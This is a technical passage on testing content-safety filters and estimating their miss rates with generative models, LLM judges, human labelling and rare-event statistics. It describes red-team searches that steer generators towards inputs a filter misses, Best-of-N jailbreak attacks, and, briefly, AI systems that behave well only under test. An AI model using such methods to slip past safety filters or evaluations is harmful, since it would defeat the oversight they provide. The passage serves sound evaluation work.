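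A tester can avoid this by running an open-weight generator without a filter, and may have to train it further if its developers left harmful images out of its training data. But in many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even synthetic ones, so nobody there can lawfully generate them to find which ones a filter misses. Looking for false alarms is risky too, because a search that starts from an innocent family photograph and raises the filter's score may end up producing illegal material. To measure false alarms in these filters, testers need real photographs that are known to be harmless. Measuring misses has to be done by organisations that may lawfully hold the real material.

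## Checking that the errors found are real errors

Suppose a tester asks a generator for a picture of a street fight, and the filter passes the result. The test records a miss, but the filter has made an error only if the picture shows a fight. The generator may have drawn two people hugging instead, in which case the label was not preserved and the filter was right. Or the picture may be too garbled to show anything, in which case the input is not valid and neither "harmful" nor "harmless" is a meaningful answer. Somebody has to look at the pictures to distinguish these cases.

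### Why apparent errors collect the generator's mistakes

Here is an invented test with 10,000 images, all generated from prompts for fights.

| What the image shows | Images | Images that the filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fight | 9,700 | 194 (2%) |
| Something harmless | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Nothing recognisable | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The generator failed to depict a fight in only 3% of the images, but those images account for 270 of the 464 apparent misses (58%). This is because the filter passes most of them and very few of the images that do show fights. As with GPT-3's paraphrases, a better filter would make real errors an even smaller share of the apparent misses.

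Pushing images towards the decision boundary makes false errors more likely. The search looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the filter's classification. If it starts from an image of a fight, it may produce a fight that the filter misclassifies, but it may also turn the fight into something else or ruin the image. A good filter's boundary is close to where people would draw the line, so when an image crosses it, the correct label has often changed too. The search also moves away from typical latent codes, and generators produce more broken images from codes unlike those they were trained on.

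A random sample of everything a generator made can contain very few wrong labels. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that makes new versions of existing images with a language model and a diffusion model. People checked 300 versions drawn at random, whether or not the classifier got them wrong, and found only one that no longer matched its label. Selected or steered inputs match their intended labels much less often. Only 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases that got past Redwood's filter were injurious, and in one sample of ALICE's statements from toxic prompts, only 40% were toxic.

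### From 95 apparent errors to four

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough count. It compares GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Each type of model generated images for five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs, teddy bears and pizzas.

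Every search began with an image the classifier labeled correctly. The program made 25 variants by adding random noise to the image's latent code and kept the ten closest to an error, measured by the gap between the classifier's confidence in the correct class and in the highest-scoring wrong class. It recombined these, added more noise and repeated until the classifier gave a wrong answer or 250 rounds had passed. It doubled the noise whenever a round brought no improvement. The researchers ran every search with two starting noise sizes, one ten times the other.

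They then showed each apparent error to two people, who either chose the class they saw or answered that the image didn't belong to the task. 364 people took part. The table gives the results for the larger steps. Each cell shows the number of apparent errors, then how many were valid, then how many of the valid ones still had the right label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
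| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| Small photographs | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

For house numbers, the diffusion model produced 95 usable starting images, and the search made the classifier fail on every one. Both assessors recognised a digit in only 22 of the results, and only four of those still showed the digit that the tester had asked for, so about 4% of the apparent errors were real. For pizzas, the same kind of generator produced 73 apparent errors. All 73 were valid, and 63 still showed a pizza, so about 86% were real.

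Across all 15 combinations, about a third of the apparent errors were real (363 of 1,104). Ranking the generators by apparent errors also gives the wrong order. On house numbers, the diffusion model had the most apparent errors but the fewest real ones, while the GAN had nearly four times as many real errors.

The gap between house numbers and pizzas is probably due in part to the classifiers' accuracy. The house-number classifier was 95% accurate and the pizza classifier 75%, so the pizza search had more real errors to find. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the pizza classifier was also used for the teddy bears, and only 46 of the 82 valid teddy bear images kept their label.

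Smaller steps helped surprisingly little, giving 271 real errors out of 715, or 38%. With the diffusion model, the share of real errors rose from 4% to 23% on house numbers but fell from 43% to 37% on small photographs. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation across all generators. They attribute this to the condition, which keeps pulling the image towards the requested class, and to a rule that kept the codes within the range seen in training.

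The researchers dropped images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. They still calculated their percentages out of all apparent errors, so the 73 house-number images removed at the first stage may include some that one assessor could read and some that neither could. A tester would want these two groups counted separately. An image on which people disagree is a poor test of a classifier, but a large number of them would show that the search was finding ambiguous images instead of errors.

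### Likelihood, a second classifier and distance

Labels cost money, so testers look for automatic substitutes. One candidate is the generator's own likelihood, p(x | c). An image that is supposed to show a dog but shows a cat should be improbable under the condition "dog", so a program could discard it.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) explains why this fails. If a model is 99.999% sure an image shows a cat, gives the remaining 0.001% to "dog", and the classes are equally common, the image is 99,999 times as probable under "cat" as under "dog". That is a difference of log₂ 99,999, or about 17 bits. But the log-probability of a whole image runs to thousands of bits and varies between ordinary images by far more than 17, so a cat labelled "dog" doesn't get an unusually low log-probability. Training gives little incentive to do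 better, because with ten classes, a model that ignores the label altogether loses only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per image.

Likelihood also fails to catch some meaningless images. The researchers blended pairs of small photographs from different classes, pixel by pixel, and set a likelihood cut-off below which an image would count as unreal. Every blend from all 1,179 pairs passed, although only 78.6% of real test photographs did. The check worked well on handwritten digits, where all the blends passed for only 0.5% of pairs. It stopped working when the researchers put photographs behind the digits, although a classifier could still tell the digits apart easily. The background contributes so much to the likelihood that the digit has little effect on it.

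A second classifier can at least check the label, as RiskyDiff's CLIP term does. But a classifier that is accurate on real images may not be accurate on generated ones. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) run images from their tool, LATTE, through pairs of classifiers. Their two house-number classifiers were 96.2% and 95.6% accurate on real test images, so they could disagree on at most 8.3% of those. They disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 LATTE images. At least one classifier must have been wrong on each of those 4,991 images that had a single right answer, and neither could have served as a reliable check on the other.

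Testers also measure how much an image has changed from the starting image, assuming that a small change preserves the label. Merabishvili and colleagues required a structural similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical, and also limited the pixel distance. People reviewed only the images that passed, and still rejected about half of the digits and small photographs made without the pull towards the average. One short stroke turns a 1 into a 7, so no single distance can separate harmless changes from those that alter the label.

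*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compares 13 image measures, mostly distances of this kind, with people's judgements of validity. It treats validation as a task to be learned from human labels and uses active learning, in which a program chooses the images for people to label next. This reduces the labelling but doesn't remove it.

### Language models as labellers

For text, the usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the input or answer and decides whether it is harmful. Some measurements look reassuring. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether chatbots had given usable harmful help, and a person labelled 185 of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86. Kappa is

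κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

Kappa can be high even when there are errors that matter a lot in a search for misses. *SARSteer* (2025) reports the full comparison for 500 chatbot answers.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
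|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people 90.8% of the time (kappa 0.81). It found nearly all the unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%), often because of their topic. Suppose a judge with these error rates checks 1,000 texts that got past a filter, of which 50 are harmful. It would flag about 49 of the harmful texts and 130 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 27% of the flagged texts would be real misses by the filter.

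Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge disagreed with human experts on 36 of 270 answers, and in 26 of those it overlooked a subtle harm. A tester can therefore correct only for the errors of a particular judge on a particular kind of text. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges recognise violence better than unsafe financial advice.

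The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four specialised judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that chatbots gave under attack. On subsets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance, and changing their thresholds didn't help. This is much weaker agreement than a kappa of 0.86, but the samples were very different. In this study, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges were also older and smaller than current frontier models. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges' accuracy on ordinary text, but it applies quite directly to a tester who uses a judge only on inputs that another model has flagged as suspicious.

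The more attempts an attack makes, the more false flags the judge is likely to produce. One attack in the same study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000, and one is enough to count as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed.

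Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. When all the other judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were wrong about an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed at 54%. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check other models' outputs, and 26% of the invalid outputs got past all 14.

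Disagreement between judges helps identify unreliable verdicts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on borderline items. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, added a random string or swapped the order of two arguments. When they argued with the models, many more verdicts changed, usually from right to wrong. The best predictor of an unstable verdict was a narrow majority among the nine models. Testers can therefore have people check divided cases first, but people should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because unanimous judges can all be wrong.

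### Counting every changed answer

Some tools count failures without checking which label is correct. LATTE converts a starting image into a latent code, moves it part of the way towards the code of an image from another class, and turns the result back into an image. It counts a failure if the classifier labels the new image differently from the starting image. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, use the same rule for BayesWarp, which directly alters pixels in the regions that most influence the classifier. Both tools came out in June 2026 and counted thousands of failures per classifier. For example, LATTE counted 2,982 for a digit classifier that is 99% accurate on real test images.

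The LATTE paper says that changed predictions are "not interpreted as definitive semantic errors", and the BayesWarp paper calls them violations of "decision-stability". The word "failure" suggests that a prediction is wrong, but no human labels show how many of the changes were wrong.

Even a perfect classifier could have a high failure count. LATTE moves a digit 8 three-tenths of the way towards a particular 9. If it went all the way, the image would be a 9, and a perfect classifier would have to change its answer somewhere along the path. LATTE counts any change within the first three-tenths as a failure, even a correct one. The developers chose three-tenths because longer moves produced more failures but also took the images further from their starting points, as measured by a separate vision model. By that measure, LATTE's images stayed closer to their starting points on average than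 those from two older tools, but the average doesn't measure how many images changed class.

The count also omits errors in which the answer should have changed but didn't, so a filter that passes everything would have a count of zero. If a tester gradually turns a grumpy parking note into a threat and the filter keeps passing it, the filter has missed a threat, but the count doesn't increase.

Counts of changed answers are still useful for comparing how sensitive two versions of a filter are to the same edits, as long as the tester doesn't assume that the steadier version is more accurate. The inputs that changed the filter's answers are also easy to collect as candidates for people to label. Further training on the failures BayesWarp found improved the classifiers, which suggests that a fair number were real errors.

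### A labelling procedure

A tester who wants to count real errors can proceed as follows.

1. Write the definition before generating anything, with examples on both sides of the line, and state exactly what labellers should judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer counted as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A definition based on practical danger would have produced different labels for the same answers.
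2. Hide the condition, the filter's decision and its score. Ask an open question, such as "What does this show?", because people who know that they should be looking at a 7 may be more willing to see one. Mix in inputs on which the filter and the condition agree, so that labellers don't learn to expect errors.
3. Test the labellers. Maryam and colleagues put an image with an obvious answer into every survey and excluded anyone who got it wrong. Outside labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten examples before they could start.
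4. Have two people label each input independently, and a third settle disagreements. Keep the original labels and report how often the first two agreed.
5. Offer "meaningless" and "unsure" as separate answers, and report both. In their study of HyNeA, Weißl and colleagues report the share of "unsure" answers as an ambiguity score.
6. Ask for a severity grade for anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a scale from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counts 3 and above as harmful. With grades, a developer can move the cut-off later without paying for new labels.

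Giving raters an "unsure" option can change the results considerably. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 chatbot answers as safe, harmful or ambiguous and then settled their disagreements. They found 108 answers (45%) ambiguous, and GPT-4o's verdict matched the human label on 103 of the other 132. That rate of ambiguity is not typical, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges disagreed. But a search near the boundary also selects difficult cases, and a form with only two options would have turned all 108 into apparent successes or failures.

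Finally, the tester should report the number of real errors found per label. A generator can raise the count of apparent errors by making bad images, but each bad image that someone has to label lowers the number of real errors per label. The table assumes two labels per image and leaves out the work of settling disagreements.

| Test | Labels | Real errors | Labels per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
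| House numbers, diffusion model, larger steps | 190 | 4 | 48 |
| House numbers, GAN, larger steps | 166 | 15 | 11 |
| Pizzas, diffusion model, larger steps | 146 | 63 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits, fixed pull towards the average (ψ = 0.6) | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Handwritten digits, pull adjusted for each code | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |

The last two rows come from Merabishvili and colleagues. Adjusting the pull for each code gave more real errors per starting code, but the fixed pull gave more per label, although with 25 images in each group the difference could be due to chance. Generating a few hundred more digits takes almost no compute, so a tester who pays for labels would have little reason to prefer the adjusted version. With a slow diffusion model and cheap labels, the adjusted version could be the better choice.

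## Estimating how often the filter fails

In the test of the threat filter, people labeled 900 of 1,000 generated messages as threats, and the filter missed 243 of them, or 27%. A second batch of 900 threats would give a slightly different count, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 30%. This interval accounts only for random variation between samples. The tester had asked for threats without any violent word, and if the prompt had asked for blunt threats, the same filter might have missed 1%. The miss rate therefore depends on the distribution of inputs the tester samples as well as on the filter.

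OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how often a new model will produce disallowed content after release. One simulates ordinary use, and the other measures the rate on real prompts selected for being difficult. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories. These included all four where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only two of the five where it had changed less.

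### When the sample contains no misses

A good filter may catch every harmful text in the sample. If it misses a share p of harmful texts, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and it catches N independently drawn texts with probability

(1 − p)^N.

To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, the tester sets this probability to 5%. Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

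p ≈ 3/N.

If a filter catches all 1,000 harmful texts in a sample, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.3%. With no misses in 100,000, the bound is 0.003%. If the true miss rate were above the bound, the filter would catch every text in the sample less than 5% of the time. Catching every text is weak evidence that the miss rate is much lower than the bound. A filter that misses one harmful text in 2,000 would still catch every text in a sample of 1,000 about 61% of the time.

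N counts only the harmful texts. Redwood's readers labelled 100,033 snippets but found only 2,447 injuries. If a filter had caught all of them, the upper bound on missed injuries would have been 0.12% of injuries, or 3 per 100,000 snippets of any kind. Testers should say which of these two rates they are reporting.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose a generator writes 20 near-identical versions of each of 50 threats, and the filter treats all versions of a threat alike. The 1,000 samples then give only 50 independent results, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

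Wrong labels matter more as the rate falls. Suppose 0.1% of the texts that a filter passes are harmful. A language model checks them, recognises 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 0.595% of the texts, nearly six times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction,

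true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f),

where f is the rate of wrong flags and r is the share of harmful texts that the labeller recognises. Here it gives (0.595% − 0.5%) / 0.945 ≈ 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on f. If the tester believes that f is 0.4%, the corrected share doubles to 0.2%, and if the tester believes that it is 0.6%, the share comes out negative. For very rare misses, it is usually safer to have people check everything that the model flags.

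### Matching the sample to real traffic

The earlier example with three kinds of threats used the generator's proportions and gave a miss rate of 0.645%. Suppose real users write threats in different proportions, with far more horoscopes.

| Kind | Generator's share | Real share | Weight | Miss rate | Contribution to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 90% | 85% | 0.94 | 0.1% | 0.085% |
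| Indirect | 9.9% | 10% | 1.01 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Horoscope | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 60% | 3.0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 3.6% |

The real miss rate is 3.6%, more than five times the generator's. The filter and its mistakes are the same in both cases.

A tester can still estimate the real rate from the generator's texts by weighting each text, a method called importance sampling. If t(x) is the probability of text x in real traffic, the weight is w(x) = t(x) / p(x | c), and the estimate is the average of w(x) · miss(x) over the sample, where miss(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The generator writes horoscopes a fiftieth as often as users do, so each one gets a weight of 50. The generator must give a nonzero probability to every text that could cause a miss.

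The weighted estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any single sample can be far off. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no horoscopes, and the estimate is then near 0.6%. The estimate is also near 0.6% if the sample contains horoscopes but the filter catches them all. Each missed horoscope adds 50/1,000, or five percentage points, to the estimate.

| Missed horoscopes in the sample | Chance | Typical estimate |
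|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0.6% |
| One | 33% | 5.6% |
| Two or more | 12% | 10.6% or more |

The most likely estimate is therefore too low by a factor of six, and hardly any sample gives a figure close to 3.6%. The error is also undetectable from the data, because a sample without missed horoscopes looks just like one from a filter that handles them well.

A better plan is to prompt the generator for each kind separately. With 400 explicit threats, 400 indirect ones and 200 horoscopes, the tester measures three miss rates and averages them, weighting each by that kind's real share. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.24 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the weighted random sample of the same size. The random sample would need about 250,000 texts to match that precision.

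Weighting by kind only works if the tester knows that the horoscopes exist and how common they are. The 5% has to be estimated from real messages, and the miss rate depends heavily on it. If horoscopes were 2% of real threats and explicit threats were 88%, the miss rate would be 1.8%. The method also assumes that the generator's horoscopes are as hard for the filter to catch as the ones people write.

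### Correcting for steering

Inputs that a tester has steered towards errors or towards the decision boundary need weights too. Steered sampling draws from q(x) = p(x | c) · exp(b · r(x)) / Z, so the weight that restores the generator's own proportions is

p(x | c) / q(x) = Z · exp(−b · r(x)).

The estimate gives less weight to texts that the steering favoured more. At b = 20 in the example, 60% of the texts got past the filter. The weights are about 0.001 for a horoscope, 60 for an indirect threat and 161 for an explicit one. With these weights, the estimate averages the correct 0.645%.

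However, 1,000 texts drawn at b = 20 include about 993 horoscopes and only one or two indirect threats. In about 92% of such samples, the filter misses none of the few texts that aren't horoscopes, and the corrected estimate is about 0.06%, a tenth of the true rate. In most of the remaining samples, a single missed indirect threat raises the estimate to about 6%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The steered distribution gives too little probability to failures that are common under the original one, so their weights become very large. At b = 20, the tester would need about 70 times as many texts as with plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. At b = 5, the tester would need about a fifth fewer than with plain sampling.

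Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any method of finding failures can also give a failure rate if the tester can compute these ratios. Many searches can't be corrected this way because nobody can calculate q(x). Redwood's contractors rewrote snippets by hand, and their rewrites have no known probability. ALICE's beam search kept the highest-scoring sentences instead of drawing at random. Averaging the results of such a search measures only how often the search succeeds.

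A tester who wants both to study inputs near the filter's threshold and to estimate its failure rate can decide in advance how likely each text is to be labelled. For a filter that blocks at 0.5, people might label every passed text that scores above 0.3 and a random 1% of the passed texts that score lower. Each text in the random sample then gets a weight of 100, so a single miss among them will dominate the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a system that uses such weights and flags any estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted items.

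### A filter that asks for another text

Estimating the failure rate of Redwood's injury filter required a different weight because the generator replaced each blocked sentence until one passed. The failure rate was therefore the share of accepted sentences that contained an injury.

Let a(u) be the share of the generator's sentences that the filter passes for a story opening u. If a random sentence for that opening is injurious and passes with probability m(u), the accepted sentence is injurious with probability m(u) / a(u). Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the failure rate as

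(1/N) · Σ missᵢ / a(uᵢ),

adding up over the N labelled snippets. They worked out a(u) by generating 100 more sentences for an opening and counting how many passed.

Dividing the misses by the number of sentences that passed would give the wrong answer. In an invented example, two openings are equally common, one about a tea party and one about a battle. The filter passes 90% of the tea party sentences and never misses an injury in them. It passes 10% of the battle sentences, and 0.1% of all battle sentences are missed injuries.

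| Opening | Sentences that pass | Missed injuries | Failure rate of accepted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea party | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Battle | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

Each story gets one accepted sentence, so the true failure rate is the average of 0% and 1%, or 0.5%. Dividing misses by passes gives 0.1% / (90% + 10%) = 0.1%, which is five times too low because the battle supplies only a tenth of the sentences that pass in the test but half of the accepted sentences in use. Dividing by a(u) corrects for this by giving each missed battle sentence a weight of 10.

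The estimate for the original filter was 3.0 failures per 100,000 accepted sentences, with an interval from 0 to 7.0. It is based on two misses, at least one of which is debatable. Their weights must have added up to about three.

The interval is probably too narrow. The team calculated it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing one and recomputes the estimate, so it can only reuse weights already in that sample. Weights can go up to 100, for openings where only one sentence in 100 passes, and one miss with that weight would have raised the estimate from 3 to about 103 per 100,000. The interval's lower end of zero is also unrealistic if either miss was real, because the filter would then have let an injury through.

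### Rates too small to sample directly

To show that a filter misses fewer than one harmful text in a million, a tester would have to label about three million harmful texts without finding a miss. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such low rates with less work, mostly to measure how often a language model produces a particular rare output. A program can usually check for that output, but applying these methods to a filter's misses also requires someone to confirm that the texts are harmful.

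Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular token. Estimating how often a filter such as Llama Guard 3 fails is a similar problem, in which the token is "safe" and the inputs are harmful texts. They tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

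Two of their methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the token and weight them by p/q. This assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, but it does assume that the search can find the inputs that matter. The other two never look for such an input. They record the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolate:

- One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the score of the chosen token and the highest score of any token. It did barely better than always guessing the same probability.
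- The other splits the internal numbers for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so that n inputs yield n² artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling was the most accurate method overall, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. They found that the independence assumption mainly causes overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a filter might prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

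The estimated miss rate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose a filter's raw scores for harmful texts lie, on average, four standard deviations above the threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the filter misses about 3 in 100,000 of these texts. If they follow a logistic distribution with the same average and spread, it misses about 7 in 10,000, which is 22 times as many. The two curves are similar in the middle, where nearly all of a small sample falls. A kind of text that the filter handles poorly, such as the horoscopes, could also form a separate cluster of low scores that neither curve predicts.

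Parulekar and Liu instead use multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. For a filter that blocks at 0.5, the chain might be

P(s < 0.5) = P(s < 0.9) · P(s < 0.7 | s < 0.9) · P(s < 0.5 | s < 0.7),

where s is the score of a harmful text. If each factor is 10%, the product is one in 1,000, and six such factors would reach one in a million. At each level, the program keeps the samples that got far enough, copies them and varies the copies at random without letting them fall back. It assumes that the failures can be reached in this way. If texts just below 0.9 never lead to the horoscopes, the program will leave them out. Parulekar and Liu vary a model's internal numbers instead of texts, so their results also depend on how well a fitted distribution describes those numbers.

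In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea using only a model's answers. They turn random points into prompts by choosing the nearest tokens in another model's vocabulary, then move in stages towards prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They needed as few as 200 runs, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probabilities varied with the model that supplied the vocabulary, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

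Another approach changes the generator. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They shift the chatbot's internal numbers to make it less safe, sample answers from this version, and weight them to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They mix in some of the original chatbot's probabilities so that no possible answer has a probability of zero. The unsafe version must still produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, in roughly similar proportions, or the weights will vary too much.

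Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model, limiting how far it moves from the original and checking during training whether a few samples have begun to dominate the weights. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion and compared its estimates with reference probabilities. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the GPT-2 estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A true rate of one in 100 million could therefore be estimated as anything from about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. Such an estimate is still informative, because plain sampling would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

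The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also learns where to sample, but it changes the inputs. In the paper's maths problems, a small set of inputs caused most of the failures, which makes the failures easier to find. A filter with many unrelated weaknesses would be harder to measure this way.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that keeps the original generator. The method pauses a language model at intervals while it writes many texts in parallel, copies the unfinished texts that look promising, and drops some of the others. Copies split the weight of the original text equally, so if a text with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each gets 0.0001. When texts are dropped, the surviving texts in their group take over their weight. At the end, the program adds up the weights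 of the texts that show the failure.

ALICE also favoured promising unfinished sentences, but it kept no record of what it discarded. With the weights, the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program picks promising texts, and a poor choice only makes it noisier. People would have to label only the finished texts. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues thought there was most likely no unbiased alternative to plain sampling, but this method provides one for text from a language model. A single run can still miss a rare kind of failure.

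### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be once there are many more inputs than in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring, for each test query, the probability P that a chatbot gives a particular harmful response. They convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log P) and assume that, for the highest scores,

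log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a·ψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. This assumes that the tail has the shape of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme values approach under fairly general conditions.

The assumption means that −log P for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. In base 10, −log P has shrunk from 3 to 2, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for 10,000 queries is then 10^(−1.33), or 4.6%, and for 100,000 it is 13%.

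When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. In their main test of the worst query, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the sample.

A tester could apply the same method to the lowest scores that a filter gives to harmful texts. This works only if the ten lowest scores belong to the same tail as the misses that appear later. If the sample contains no horoscopes, the line describes only the tail of the scores for indirect threats, and the score of the first horoscope in real use will fall far outside the forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge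 is doubtful when attackers adapt.

### Users who choose their inputs

A filter's miss rate puts only an upper limit on the work an attacker needs. At a miss rate of 0.645%, someone who submits randomly generated threats has an even chance of getting one through within 108 attempts. At 3 in 100,000, the upper bound when a sample of 100,000 contains no misses, the same chance would take about 23,000 attempts, which a program can make quickly unless the company limits them. Anyone who learns from the failed attempts will need fewer than this.

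A failure rate measured for one request may not apply when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat the chatbot's safety training. For one question about making somebody feel inferior, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most effective paraphrase. These rates are for a chatbot's answers, but a filter that reacts to particular wording could have the same weakness.

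In principle, a tester could cover attackers too, by sampling from a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting AI systems that behave well only while they are being tested. If every input had a probability of at least δ and the total probability of failure were below δ, no input could cause a failure. But there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of just 20 tokens, so δ could be at most about 10⁻⁹⁴. Researchers have checked their estimates against known answers only down to about 10⁻⁹.

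## Whether the generator's training data limits the failures found

Every estimate in the previous section depends on the generator being able to write the texts that the filter misses. A generator learns what to write from its training data, so it may seem that it can only reveal failures resembling something in that data. This worry combines four separate limits:

- The generator may be unable to produce an input at all.
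- It may produce the input too rarely for any budget.
- It may share the filter's idea of harm, and therefore its blind spots.
- Later training may have narrowed its output or taught it to refuse.

### Inputs with zero probability

A language model almost never rules out a text completely, because at every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Sampling settings can rule texts out, however. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. If four words could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, setting p to 0.9 drops the fourth, so the program can't generate any threat that needs that word at that point. ALICE had similar gaps because it could choose only from GPT-3's 100 most probable tokens. A tester who can set p to 1 avoids these gaps but gets more nonsense.

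Image generators can have gaps that no setting removes. A GAN whose latent code has 100 numbers can vary an image in at most 100 independent directions, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The GAN can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. This limit matters little if the GAN can still produce some images of every kind, but early GANs rarely or never produced some kinds of object.

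Bau and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared a GAN's pictures of churches with its training photographs and found that people, cars and fences covered less of the generated images. The GAN left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, and the pictures looked good without them, so a tester who saw only the output would have had no reason to suspect a gap. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the researchers also searched the GAN's inner layers for the closest match it could produce to individual images, which showed what it had omitted.

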